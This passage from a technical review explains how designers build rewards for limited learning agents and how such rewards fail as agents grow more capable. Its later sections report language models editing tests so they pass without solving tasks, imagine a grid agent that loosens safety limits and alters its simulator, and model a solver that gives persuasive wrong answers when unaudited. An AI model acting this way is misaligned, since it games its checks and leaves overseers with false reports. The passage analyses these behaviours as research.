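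Suppose the vacuum cleaner that looks one move ahead gets a bonus θ for entering the hall, starting at 0, with τ = 1, α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and λ = 0, and the record is cleared every night. The kitchen scores 1 and the hall 0, so the robot enters the hall 27 per cent of the time. When it does, g = 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The hall has no dust, so θ doesn't change yet. By the next move the record has faded to 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66. If the robot then finds 5 grams in the study, θ rises by 0.1 × 5 × 0.66 = 0.33, and the next day the robot enters the hall 34 per cent of the time. A first trip to the kitchen would have lowered θ by only 0.1 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.027. The bonus therefore tends to grow until the robot nearly always goes through the hall.

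Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge if the agent's model stays fixed and α shrinks at a suitable rate. They typically converge to a local optimum, where no small change would help but a very different set of weights might do better. In the experiments, α stayed constant and many of the birds were still learning their models, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those experiments.

Designing the reward takes little computation, because the amount grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The need for experience is a bigger problem. As long as r is zero, the agent learns nothing about which weights are better, so a bird that can't foresee any worms has to find one by chance before it can improve its weights. Sorg says that PGRD's exploration is effectively random, and he asks whether a program that designs rewards might itself need a designed reward.

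The designer also has to choose α and β. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues tried values of α between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and six values of β. Finding these settings for a new robot might use up the trial lives that PGRD was supposed to save.

### Paying for the search out of the agent's budget

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, made the comparison that Sorg had left open. They say that a reward *weakly* mitigates an agent's limits if it does better than the literal reward, whatever it cost to find. Mitigation is *strong* if the designer gains by spending part of a limited budget on finding a reward instead of spending all of it on planning with the literal one. For a computing budget B, strong mitigation means that

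best E[U_RO] of the agents that search for a reward and cost at most B
> best E[U_RO] of the ordinary agents that cost at most B

An agent that searches for a reward has to outperform an ordinary agent that can spend its whole budget on planning and so plan more deeply. Bratman and colleagues add that weak mitigation may be enough in practice if the designer keeps using the reward for a long time. Long use corresponds to a large N in the test above.

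The agent has two parts, a critic and an actor. At each step the critic picks a reward function, and the actor uses it to plan and choose an action. The critic is itself a learning agent whose actions are reward functions, and it learns from the designer's reward. It therefore has to decide when to keep a reward function that works and when to try another.

The critics tested include PGRD and AtEase, which treats each reward on a finite list like a slot machine. AtEase keeps each reward for a while before judging it, because the actor needs time to make use of a new reward and may start in a bad position that the previous one led it into. Given enough steps, AtEase very probably earns nearly as much as an agent that had the best reward on the list from the start. The number of steps it needs depends on how long each reward takes to produce its typical result.

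In the first experiment, an agent foraged in a five-by-three grid for 20,000 steps. Food worth 1 appeared at the end of one of three corridors, and every corridor also had an endless supply of food worth 0.01. The reward could depend on how recently the agent had visited a place, how often it had tried an action, and the distance to the better food. AtEase chose the weights on these three features from 5³ = 125 combinations, while PGRD could set them freely.

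When the actor looked five steps ahead, every agent with a critic collected more than the ordinary agent at the same depth. This shows only weak mitigation, because running the critic took extra time. Bratman and colleagues therefore varied the planning depth and compared the agents at equal computing time per decision. They did the same in the other experiments:

| Task | Where the agent with a critic does better |
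|---|---|
| Small foraging world | Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
| Larger foraging world with pits, correct model supplied | Below about 8 milliseconds |
| Same world, agent learns its model | At every budget tested |
| Foraging world with dark rooms, flawed model supplied | Below about 2 milliseconds, with PGRD as the critic |
| Same world, agent learns a flawed model | At every budget tested |
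| Taxi, correct model supplied | Below about 4 milliseconds, with Q-learning as the critic |

When the agents had a correct model, the ordinary agent overtook the others once it had enough time to plan. In the small foraging world, it behaved optimally when it looked 11 steps ahead. When the agents had to learn their models, the ordinary agent did not overtake the others within the limits tested, partly because the designed rewards encouraged exploration, which improved the models.

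In the taxi task, the agent picks up a passenger at one of four places and takes them to another. Each of the 36 available rewards favoured a single thing, such as reaching a particular square. AtEase did badly because it had to pick one reward for all situations, and none of the 36 worked well for the whole trip. A critic that used Q-learning could pick a different reward for each situation, which gave the actor a series of nearby goals. But this critic also did badly when the actor was still learning its model. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the actor's changing behaviour misled the critic.

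They also tested PGRD in Othello against a fixed opponent, with one reward weight per square. With a planning depth of 25 and 500 simulated paths per move, the critic nearly doubled the time the agent took. But for the same time per move, a designer did better with a critic and a smaller search than with a larger search alone.

These results are the best evidence that designing a reward can be worth the effort. However, the budget counts the computer's time per decision but not the time people spent choosing features and learning rates. The distance to the food also gives a foraging agent a lot of help.

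The ordinary agent may also have been too weak a baseline. When it had a fixed model, it learned nothing from its thousands of moves, while the critic learned throughout. A fairer baseline would have spent the critic's share of the time learning to evaluate positions. Sorg's Othello experiments included such baselines, and the general reward clearly outperformed them at only one of three planning depths. Bratman and colleagues therefore show that searching for a reward can be a better use of time than deeper planning, but not that it is the best use.

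### Rewards for agents that learn by trial and error

A change in the reward affects a planner's very next decision. In an agent that learns by trial and error, it affects behaviour only gradually, as the agent learns. Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the gradient approach to such agents in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). Their agent is a neural network that gives each action a probability, and training makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. A second network supplies an extra reward. After each stretch of play, the method does the following:

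- It adjusts the first network to earn more of the designer's reward and the extra reward combined.
- It calculates how a small change in the extra reward would have altered that adjustment, and how the altered adjustment would have affected the designer's return alone.
- It changes the extra reward in the direction that would have raised the designer's return.

Judging the adjusted network properly would take a new episode, which would double the amount of play. Zheng and colleagues instead reweight the old episode. If an action's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3, that action counts 1.5 times as much.

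In all 15 Atari games, the agent with the learned reward scored higher than the same agent with the game score alone, and in nine of them it scored more than 10 per cent higher. It also beat an agent with a small constant bonus for every step it survived, except in Space Invaders and Asterix. But the researchers tried six values of one setting and four of another and reported the best results. If they ran every combination five times, for 50 million steps each time, they used 6 billion steps per game, compared with 250 million for the ordinary agent at its default settings. The best of 24 attempts would also look somewhat better than a single attempt by luck.

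Their tests on five simulated walking and running robots are fairer because they didn't tune the method to each task. To make learning harder, they delivered the designer's reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward significantly improved results on four robots and made them worse on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant.

For agents like these, c can fall to zero after training, because a trained network chooses actions directly and the designer can discard the extra reward. A planner, however, has to calculate its reward whenever it plans, which is why the learned bonus slowed down the Atari planner described earlier.

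Designers often have a hint in mind, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal, but don't know whether it will help. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-level method for deciding how much weight to give the hint. At the inner level, an agent learns from a mixture of the designer's reward and the hint. At the outer level, a program adjusts the mixture to improve the agent's results, as measured by the designer's reward alone.

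Zheng and colleagues look only one adjustment ahead, while Gupta and colleagues consider where the learning will end up. Recording every adjustment would take more and more memory, so Gupta and colleagues instead use the fact that the adjustments are zero when learning has finished. For example, suppose a learner with a single parameter θ adjusts it by an amount proportional to 2φ − 4θ, where φ is the weight on the hint. Learning stops when this is zero, at θ = φ/2, so if φ rises by 0.1, θ will end up 0.05 higher, whatever adjustments it makes on the way. The calculation is harder with many parameters, but the computing resources it needs grow only in proportion to their number.

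Gupta and colleagues compared their method with simply adding the hint to the designer's reward. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car out of a valley.

| Task | Quality of the hint | Score with the hint simply added | Score with the two-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Good | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole | Bad | 9.0 | 475.5 |
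| MountainCar | Good | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar | Partly useful | 0.63 | 0.90 |

In CartPole, the two-level method scores 11.7 points lower than adding the hint directly when the hint is good, and 466.5 points higher when it is bad. Ignoring the method's extra computation, adding the hint directly is therefore better only if the designer is more than about 97.5 per cent sure that the hint is good. Potential-based shaping would be a safeguard that takes less computation, but Gupta and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the average update of this type of learner and can make the updates noisier.

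### The work that people do

With these methods, people still choose the features, hints and settings. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of practitioners in which 92 per cent said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent considered the rewards they had designed suboptimal.

The researchers also ran simulations with the hungry and thirsty creature and observed experts as they designed rewards for it. In both studies they found what they call overfitting, where a reward suited one learning algorithm, or one choice of its settings, and did worse with another. Overfitting is partly intended in the optimal reward problem, because the reward is supposed to suit the agent. But the designer may have to design a new reward whenever someone replaces the algorithm, which adds another D. If a company changes its learning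 algorithm every year, the benefit from each reward has to make up for D within a year.

The experts also tended to judge each situation separately and give better situations higher rewards. But the agent adds up rewards over time, so it may prefer a small reward it can collect at every step to a large one it can collect only occasionally.

### Rewards written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave much of this work to a language model in *Eureka*. GPT-4 read the source code of a simulated robot task and a description of the goal, then wrote 16 reward functions as short programs. The system trained an agent with each one, sent GPT-4 the results of the best, and prompted it for 16 more. A search of five rounds took 80 training runs. The resulting rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

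A search with only 80 candidates can succeed because the language model has already learned a lot about which rewards tend to work. Using the model mainly saves the designer the work of choosing features. Language models have become much better at programming since 2023, so the training runs probably take up a larger share of the resources today. The comparison with human experts also leaves half of the cost-benefit test unanswered, because using the 80 training runs to tune the learning algorithm might have improved the robots too.

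The search gets harder when a designer trains two language models that respond to each other. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a *solver*, which answers a question or abstains, and an *auditor*, which can flag the answer as wrong. In their introductory example, the designer assigns a value of 1 to a correct answer that the auditor accepts, 0.5 to a wrong answer that it catches, 0.1 to an abstention, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to a wrong answer that the auditor misses. The rewards that train the two models can differ from these values.

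A simplified version of their model shows why the designer's values may not make good rewards. Suppose the solver gains Ω from giving a persuasive wrong answer but loses P if the auditor checks it. Honest and dishonest answers then pay the solver equally well if the auditor checks with probability

Ω / P

Suppose also that the auditor earns k for catching a wrong answer, pays f for a false alarm and pays a for every check. Checking and not checking pay equally well if the solver is honest with probability

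(k − a) / (k + f)

With Ω = 0.2, P = 2, k = 1, a = 0.1 and f = 0.5, the auditor and solver are in equilibrium when the auditor checks 10 per cent of answers and the solver is honest 60 per cent of the time. Doubling the solver's penalty P halves the checking rate to 5 per cent but leaves honesty at 60 per cent, because the auditor's incentives haven't changed. Raising the auditor's reward k from 1 to 3 increases honesty to 83 per cent.

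The designer would prefer a solver that is always honest and an auditor that seldom has to check. No fixed reward keeps the models in that state in this game, because a solver that nobody checks gains by giving wrong answers. Even the balance in the example is generally unstable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards while the models learn. A controller picks a set of rewards from a list, trains both models with it for a while, pauses to measure the result by the designer's values, and picks again. One of their controllers uses *Thompson sampling*, which randomly draws a plausible value for each set based on the results so far and picks the set with the highest draw, so it also tries sets whose value is still uncertain.

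The choice among candidate rewards takes place within a single training run, so the designer doesn't have to train a new model for each one. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, Agarwal and colleagues report 52 per cent fewer hallucinations on programming problems than with their best alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, they report 32 per cent fewer than with a fixed reward for right and wrong answers. They also say that it took a comparable time to train good models. A person still has to write the list of rewards and assign a value to each outcome.

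### Distance from the original reward

Some researchers measure how far a new reward departs from the original and treat larger departures as worse. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), Banihashem, Singla and colleagues look for a small change to the reward that keeps an agent from choosing forbidden actions and still lets it perform well under the original reward. They prove that finding a change even close to the smallest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

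For the vacuum cleaner that looks one move ahead, the literal reward is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. The designer can send the robot to the hall by raising the hall's reward to just over 1, which puts the new reward a distance of about 1 from the literal one. If she instead raises the hall's reward and lowers the kitchen's by just over 0.5 each, the robot takes the same route and the straight-line distance is only √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. The earlier bonus of 2 for the hall is a distance of 2 from the literal reward.

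The distance between the agent's reward and the designer's own preferences is a sensible measure of cost if someone pays out the reward, as an owner pays a manager, or if larger departures carry larger risks. It doesn't measure the designer's effort, because typing a bonus of 2 into the program takes no more work than typing 0.5, and finding the smallest change that works may take more work than typing either number.

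## Designer errors, and rewards that stop fitting a more capable agent

The distance between two rewards doesn't show whether the designer changed the reward on purpose, to make up for something the agent can't do, or tried to write down her preferences and got them wrong. For example, a bonus of 0.2 for taking the queen is a compensation if she knows that queens don't matter in themselves and has checked that her weak chess program wins more games with the bonus. The same bonus is a mistake if it never occurred to her that a program might prefer a queen to a checkmate.

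A designer who solves the optimal reward problem has some protection against mistakes in the agent's reward R, because she chooses R by how well an agent given R scores under her own reward R_O. But this protects her only for the agent and environment she tested, and only if R_O is right.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to stay upright on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Sorg, they added a small bonus for travelling in the right direction, but the bicycle went in circles without reaching the goal until they also punished travel in the wrong direction.

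To illustrate the fault with made-up numbers, suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bonus is 0.01 for every metre closer. Riding straight there earns 10. Riding in a circle 40 metres across brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer during half of each lap and takes it back during the other half. With no penalty for moving away, each lap earns 0.4, so 25 laps earn as much as the whole trip, and the bicycle can keep going. If reaching the goal ends the ride and adds 5 to the reward, circling overtakes it on the 38th lap.

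Penalising the agent 0.01 for every metre it moves away from the goal brings the total for a lap to zero. Every route from the start to the goal then earns the same net bonus of 10, whatever its length. This is potential-based shaping, with a potential of −0.01 times the distance to the goal and no discounting.

The bonus was a sensible compensation, since a beginner on a bicycle will rarely reach a distant goal by chance. The mistake was to leave out a matching penalty for riding away from the goal. Even an unskilled agent could exploit this error, and anyone who saw the bicycle circling could presumably tell that something was wrong. The queen bonus is harder to catch, because it does harm only when the program is good enough to see a checkmate.

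### A stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ask what a robot should do if its designer may have made a mistake. The limited party here is the designer, rather than the agent as in Singh and colleagues' work, because nobody can foresee every situation a robot will meet.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well on maps with dirt, grass and targets, but it has no penalty for lava, which she never thought about. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into any lava it meets. They propose that the robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one, taking into account which maps the designer had in mind when she wrote it.

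They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour on her test maps:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the average true return on the test maps when the robot follows the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward, giving more weight to candidates that make the designer's stated reward more likely.

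For example, suppose a test map has one dirt path and one grass path. The designer's preferred path is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and she can write a reward that favours dirt or one that favours grass. If β is 3, a designer who prefers dirt will write the dirt reward with probability e³/(e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95, and one who prefers grass will write it with probability 0.05. If the robot starts with even odds and receives the dirt reward, it becomes 95 per cent sure that she prefers dirt. But it learns nothing about her view of lava, because neither path crosses any. A designer who hates lava would write the dirt reward with the same probability as one who doesn't mind it.

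The robot still needs a rule for acting under its uncertainty about the true reward. Suppose a shortcut across the lava is worth 6 if lava is harmless and −4 if it isn't, while a detour is worth 2 either way. If the robot thinks lava is harmful with probability 0.2, the shortcut's expected value is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4, so a robot that maximizes expected value takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible true rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The shortcut's worst case is −4 and the detour's is 2, so the robot takes the detour.

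A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point for comparing the possible rewards. Adding the same amount to every option's score under one of those rewards doesn't change which option has the highest average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If one option scores 0 under every possible reward, the robot will choose it over any alternative that scores below 0 under even one of them. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average behaviour on the training map worked best. They suspect this is because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

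### How well the inference works

The exact calculation compares the stated reward with every reward the designer could have written, and each comparison requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares the stated reward with a random sample of alternatives. The other treats the behaviour that the stated reward produces as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, then applies a standard method for inferring a reward from demonstrations.

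They tested both in a grid world. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. In the easier tests, the cautious robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain, and it drove into lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally. It also did better in a test of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designer doesn't want. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square on the training map, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

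The harder tests gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the results were about as good as in the easier tests. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it inferred rewards from the classifier's output, which made it harder to find rewards that matched the designer's intended behaviour and to estimate the uncertainty about them.

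The method makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things, even good ones such as a pot of gold. It also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features the robot can measure, and that the designer's errors are random, which isn't true of a designer who always forgets the same kind of danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to doing better.

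### Deliberate bonuses and mistaken inferences

Inverse reward design could also go wrong if the designer deliberately chose a reward that differs from her own preferences. The problem's definition includes a model of the agent she had in mind, but the method used in the experiments assumes that this agent was nearly optimal. A reward written to compensate for an agent's known limitations breaks that assumption.

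Take the chess position from before, in which the program can checkmate at once or take the queen and then win 95 per cent of the time. A program wants to know whether its designer cares only about winning or also values a captured queen at 0.2. She could have written either reward, and β is 20. The program assumes that she expected perfect play, so it works out these values:

| What the designer really values | True return if she writes the literal reward | True return if she writes the queen bonus | Chance that she writes the queen bonus |
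|---|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 1 | 0.90 | 12% |
| Winning, plus 0.2 for the queen | 1 | 1.10 | 88% |

If the program starts with even odds and receives the bonus, it will conclude with 88 per cent confidence that she wants the queen for its own sake. In fact she added the bonus because an earlier version of the program couldn't find the checkmate.

Now suppose the program knows about the earlier version. With the literal reward, that version moved at random in this position and won half its games, for an average of 0. With the bonus, it took the queen and won 80 per cent, for an average of 0.6. Both kinds of designer would then almost certainly have written the bonus, so the odds of the two explanations stay even. The program avoids a false conclusion, but to learn which explanation is true it would have to ask the designer.

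The error doesn't always do harm. The bonus for entering the hall sends the short-sighted vacuum cleaner to the study, where a perfect planner would go anyway. A robot that wrongly concluded that its owner liked it to be in the hall would still collect 4 grams in that house. The mistake would matter in a house where the hall led nowhere.

### When the limit disappears

A robot that misreads a compensation may keep following it after it stops being useful. An ordinary agent does this even without misreading anything, because it maximises the reward it has.

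An unlimited agent gains nothing from a separate reward if its environment doesn't respond to that reward. The gain must therefore disappear as an agent improves, and it can become a loss. The gain from the hall bonus falls from 3 grams to zero. In the chess position, the queen bonus goes from a gain of 0.6 for the weak program to a loss of 0.10 for the perfect one. So a reward that the designer fitted correctly to one agent can, unchanged, be misspecified for its successor.

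In the worms-and-fish simulation, the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps penalises fish and keeps the agent eating worms, while the best reward for 26,000 steps leads it to eat fish.

If agents with these two rewards both live for 50,000 steps, the rough estimates from earlier give about 0.04 × 50,000 = 2,000 points for the worm-eater and 0.074 × 38,000 ≈ 2,800 for the fisher. An agent with the literal reward would earn about 450 less than the fisher, or about 2,350, so the outdated reward is worse than no compensation. More experience won't help, since it only makes the agent more certain that fish bring a large negative reward.

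The penalty on fish can stop fitting even if the agent's lifetime stays the same. Suppose a better learning method lets the agent learn to fish in 2,000 steps instead of 12,000. Fishing then earns more than eating worms in any lifetime longer than about 4,400 steps. Over 20,000 steps, an agent that fishes would earn about 0.074 × 18,000 ≈ 1,330 points, but one that still has the old penalty would keep eating worms and earn 800.

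The penalty on model error, by contrast, depends on the running error ρ, which averages zero when the bird's model is correct. If a designer gives the bird a model that can tell the two dark squares apart, the penalty is no longer needed, and most of it disappears over time. The bird can then take the short way through the room.

It doesn't disappear automatically, though. The program updates the error for a place only when the bird goes there, and the penalty keeps the bird away. Each correctly predicted visit reduces ρ by about a tenth, so after ten visits the penalty falls to 12 per cent of its old size. But a bird that takes the detour enters the room only when it makes a stray move. A designer who improves the model should therefore reset the recorded errors to zero.

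A small penalty also remains wherever the world is random. With Sorg's formula, ρ² averages about 0.013 for an event that happens half the time, even if the model gives it exactly the right probability. With his weight of −0.963 and three predictions to average over, that reduces the bird's reward by about 0.004 per step, compared with the 0.024 per step that it earns from worms. Even a very capable bird would therefore go slightly out of its way to avoid such an event.

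### Compensations that expire

A designer who expects the agent to improve should tie the compensation to a measurement of the agent's limit, so that the reward changes when the limit does. The penalty on model error does this, as does a bonus based on how uncertain the agent's beliefs are. A fixed reward for eating fish doesn't, because the right value depends on the agent's lifetime and learning speed, and the reward stays the same when they change.

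The recency reward measures only how long ago the bird last took each action, which isn't the same as what the bird doesn't know. Suppose the bird that can't see its worm gains a memory of the corridors it has checked. It could then eat every 8.7 steps instead of every 13.4, which adds about 0.006 per step to its reward with Sorg's weight of 0.147 on eating. But a route on which it repeats its actions every 20 steps instead of every 15 adds 0.989 × (1/15 − 1/20) ≈ 0.016 per step from the recency term. This larger gain gives the more capable bird good reason to keep wandering when it could be eating.

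An agent may also be able to influence what its reward measures. Sorg describes work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an agent earns reward whenever its model of the world becomes more accurate. That may be an excellent incentive for an agent that can only explore, but an agent that can also change its surroundings might be able to keep earning the reward by creating new things to learn.

Some fixed adjustments to a reward remain safe as the agent becomes more capable. Potential-based shaping doesn't require the designer to measure the agent's limits, and it leaves the best policy unchanged, so an agent that no longer needs the hints will still do what its designer wants. A bonus can also be too small to mislead a strong agent. A manager's bonus for sales is meant to influence a rival rather than make up for a weakness in the manager, so it becomes outdated when the rival stops paying attention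 to it, not when the manager becomes more capable.

In all other cases, the designer has to write down which limit the reward R was for and test R against the literal reward again after each upgrade. This test takes far less work than a new search because it compares only two rewards. The designer should run it before the new agent does anything important, because the designer can't tell from a higher score on R that R has stopped fitting.

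### Evidence that stronger agents do more harm

The argument so far shows that a more capable agent can do worse with an outdated reward, but not how often this happens or how much worse the agent does. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found that more capable agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. They studied small agents in simulated tasks, so their result shows that the problem has occurred but doesn't measure it in today's systems.

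*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a much stronger, theoretical claim. It compares two agents. The first knows its environment and perfectly maximises a stated reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The second follows an arbitrary policy and achieves little, good or bad. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below V†, a threshold between the values of the two agents' results.

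Their main theorem gives the least information that a stated reward must contain about the true one to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

I is the information in bits. p is the highest probability, across outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, with each outcome's probability averaged over possible environments. q is the average true reward when the agent pursues the best goal chosen without any information, plus half the standard deviation. The 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to rank enough safe ones for at least one to be available.

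The theorem doesn't specify how large these quantities are. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome, such as everything that will happen to a piece of software, might take terabytes, and that a reward might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But with the same threshold, the bracket reaches one terabyte only if q is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, so the conclusion depends on whether safe outcomes are that rare.

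The result also depends on how much the reward for one outcome reveals about the reward for another. The theorem assumes that it reveals nothing, so knowing that a designer dislikes one blackout doesn't help predict whether they will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal rewards. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. That is a strong assumption. If instead each of 1,000 outcomes in a group is independently possible with probability 0.001, at least one will be possible 63 per cent of the time, and the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to 1.6.

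The theorem also doesn't directly cover the rewards that Sorg's searches found, because it assumes that the stated reward carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward carries. A designer who tunes a reward by running the agent in its real environment adds such information. This tuning protects her as long as the agent and the environment stay the same.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about an agent that balances the stated reward against staying close to an uninformed policy. However few bits the designer can supply, some stated reward and some weight on it will make the agent do better than that policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The researchers compare this with the common practice of keeping a language model close to its original version during training, or stopping the training early.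 The proof doesn't show a designer how to find the weight.

More recent examples come from language models, which are often rewarded during training for writing programs that pass a set of tests. A model that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the problem. Marklund and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench* (2026), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, as a report of agents doing this, and imagine similar behavior in an agent that runs a power grid's software. The agent is rewarded for having few outages and for passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the new code still passes.

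Reports of models editing tests show that models can hack a reward. To show that the harm grows with capability, researchers would have to train stronger and weaker agents on the same faulty reward and judge both by the true one. Razin and colleagues' experiments come closer to this comparison. They found that longer training on a learned reward could erase or reverse that reward's early advantage. But some faults, like the bonus that taught a model to print "0", mislead weak agents more than strong ones. The harm grows with capability when finding the loophole takes more skill than doing the task.

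### Literal rewards with something missing

Giving even a strong agent the designer's literal reward can be a mistake, because that reward may itself be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dust, so it ejects the dust and collects it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race. In neither case had the designers adjusted the reward to compensate for the agent's limits. They rewarded what they could count, which left out part of what they wanted.

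Sorg's formula would rate the dust-ejecting robot as very successful, because the robot's score is the number of grams collected and it collects the same 5 grams over and over. Comparing this robot with one that has a separate reward wouldn't reveal the problem, because the comparison scores both with the faulty R_O. The proof that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward doesn't solve this problem either, because it is about R_O as written.

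An agent's limits can hide such errors. A robot that looks one move ahead will never discover that emptying its own dustbag leads to more reward later, because the first move earns nothing. If the designer improves the robot's planning, she may expose an existing fault in R_O at the same time as her compensation stops fitting. Removing the compensation won't fix R_O. To find that fault, she has to watch what the robot does, and not just its score.

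A non-literal reward can protect against an incomplete literal one. A penalty on model error would probably discourage a robot from entering terrain it couldn't predict, even if its designer hadn't thought of lava. The penalty wouldn't stop the vacuum cleaner, which can predict exactly what will happen to the dust.

Marklund and colleagues recommend that designers keep correcting the reward while the agent works, instead of setting it permanently in advance. The agent could also ask about outcomes it isn't sure of. This would help with both kinds of error, but it requires a designer who is available and an agent that asks before it acts.

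### Rewards for an agent whose response is uncertain

A designer with the right preferences may still not know exactly how an agent will respond to a reward. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a *leader* who can add rewards to certain states, up to a fixed budget, to influence a *follower* with its own reward function. In the main example, a network defender sets up fake computers to attract an attacker.

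With a hall bonus of exactly 1, the kitchen and the hall are tied for the short-sighted vacuum cleaner, and it may choose either. A bonus of 1.01 breaks the tie, but if the dust sensor reads 20 per cent too high, the robot values the kitchen at 1.2 and goes there. This small error about the robot leaves the owner with 1 gram instead of 4. The result changes abruptly because the robot goes entirely to one room or the other.

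The robot may also choose somewhat at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(2Q), where Q is the reward it sees in each room. It then goes to the hall only 50.5 per cent of the time with a bonus of 1.01, but 88 per cent of the time with a bonus of 2. The smallest change that works in the designer's model of the agent is the most likely to fail if that model is wrong, so a designer who doubts her model shouldn't minimise the distance from the original reward.

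Wu and colleagues look for rewards that keep a safe distance from such ties. They prove that one exists if the leader could get her best result, assuming the follower breaks ties in her favour, without using her whole budget. In the example, a budget of 1 only produces a tie, while a budget of 1.5 allows a margin of 0.5. Their solution still works when the follower breaks ties against the leader, when there are small errors about the follower's reward, and under some random or nearly optimal behaviour. In their numerical tests it was more robust than a standard method in every case and didn't take much more computing time.

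These guarantees concern followers that nearly maximise their reward. A program that can't see a checkmate may fall far short of the maximum, and no small margin covers the difference between it and a perfect player. A designer who expects an upgrade can still borrow the idea by testing each reward on both programs. In the chess position, the average results by her own standard are:

| Agent's reward | Weak program | Perfect program |
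|---|---|---|
| Literal reward | 0 | 1 |
| Queen bonus of 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Queen bonus of 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The smaller bonus is enough to guide the weak program, which otherwise rates all its moves equally, and too small to change the perfect program's choice. It could still mislead a strong program in a position where the better plan was ahead by less than 0.05. The shaping version, which subtracts the bonus again at the end of the game, would avoid this.
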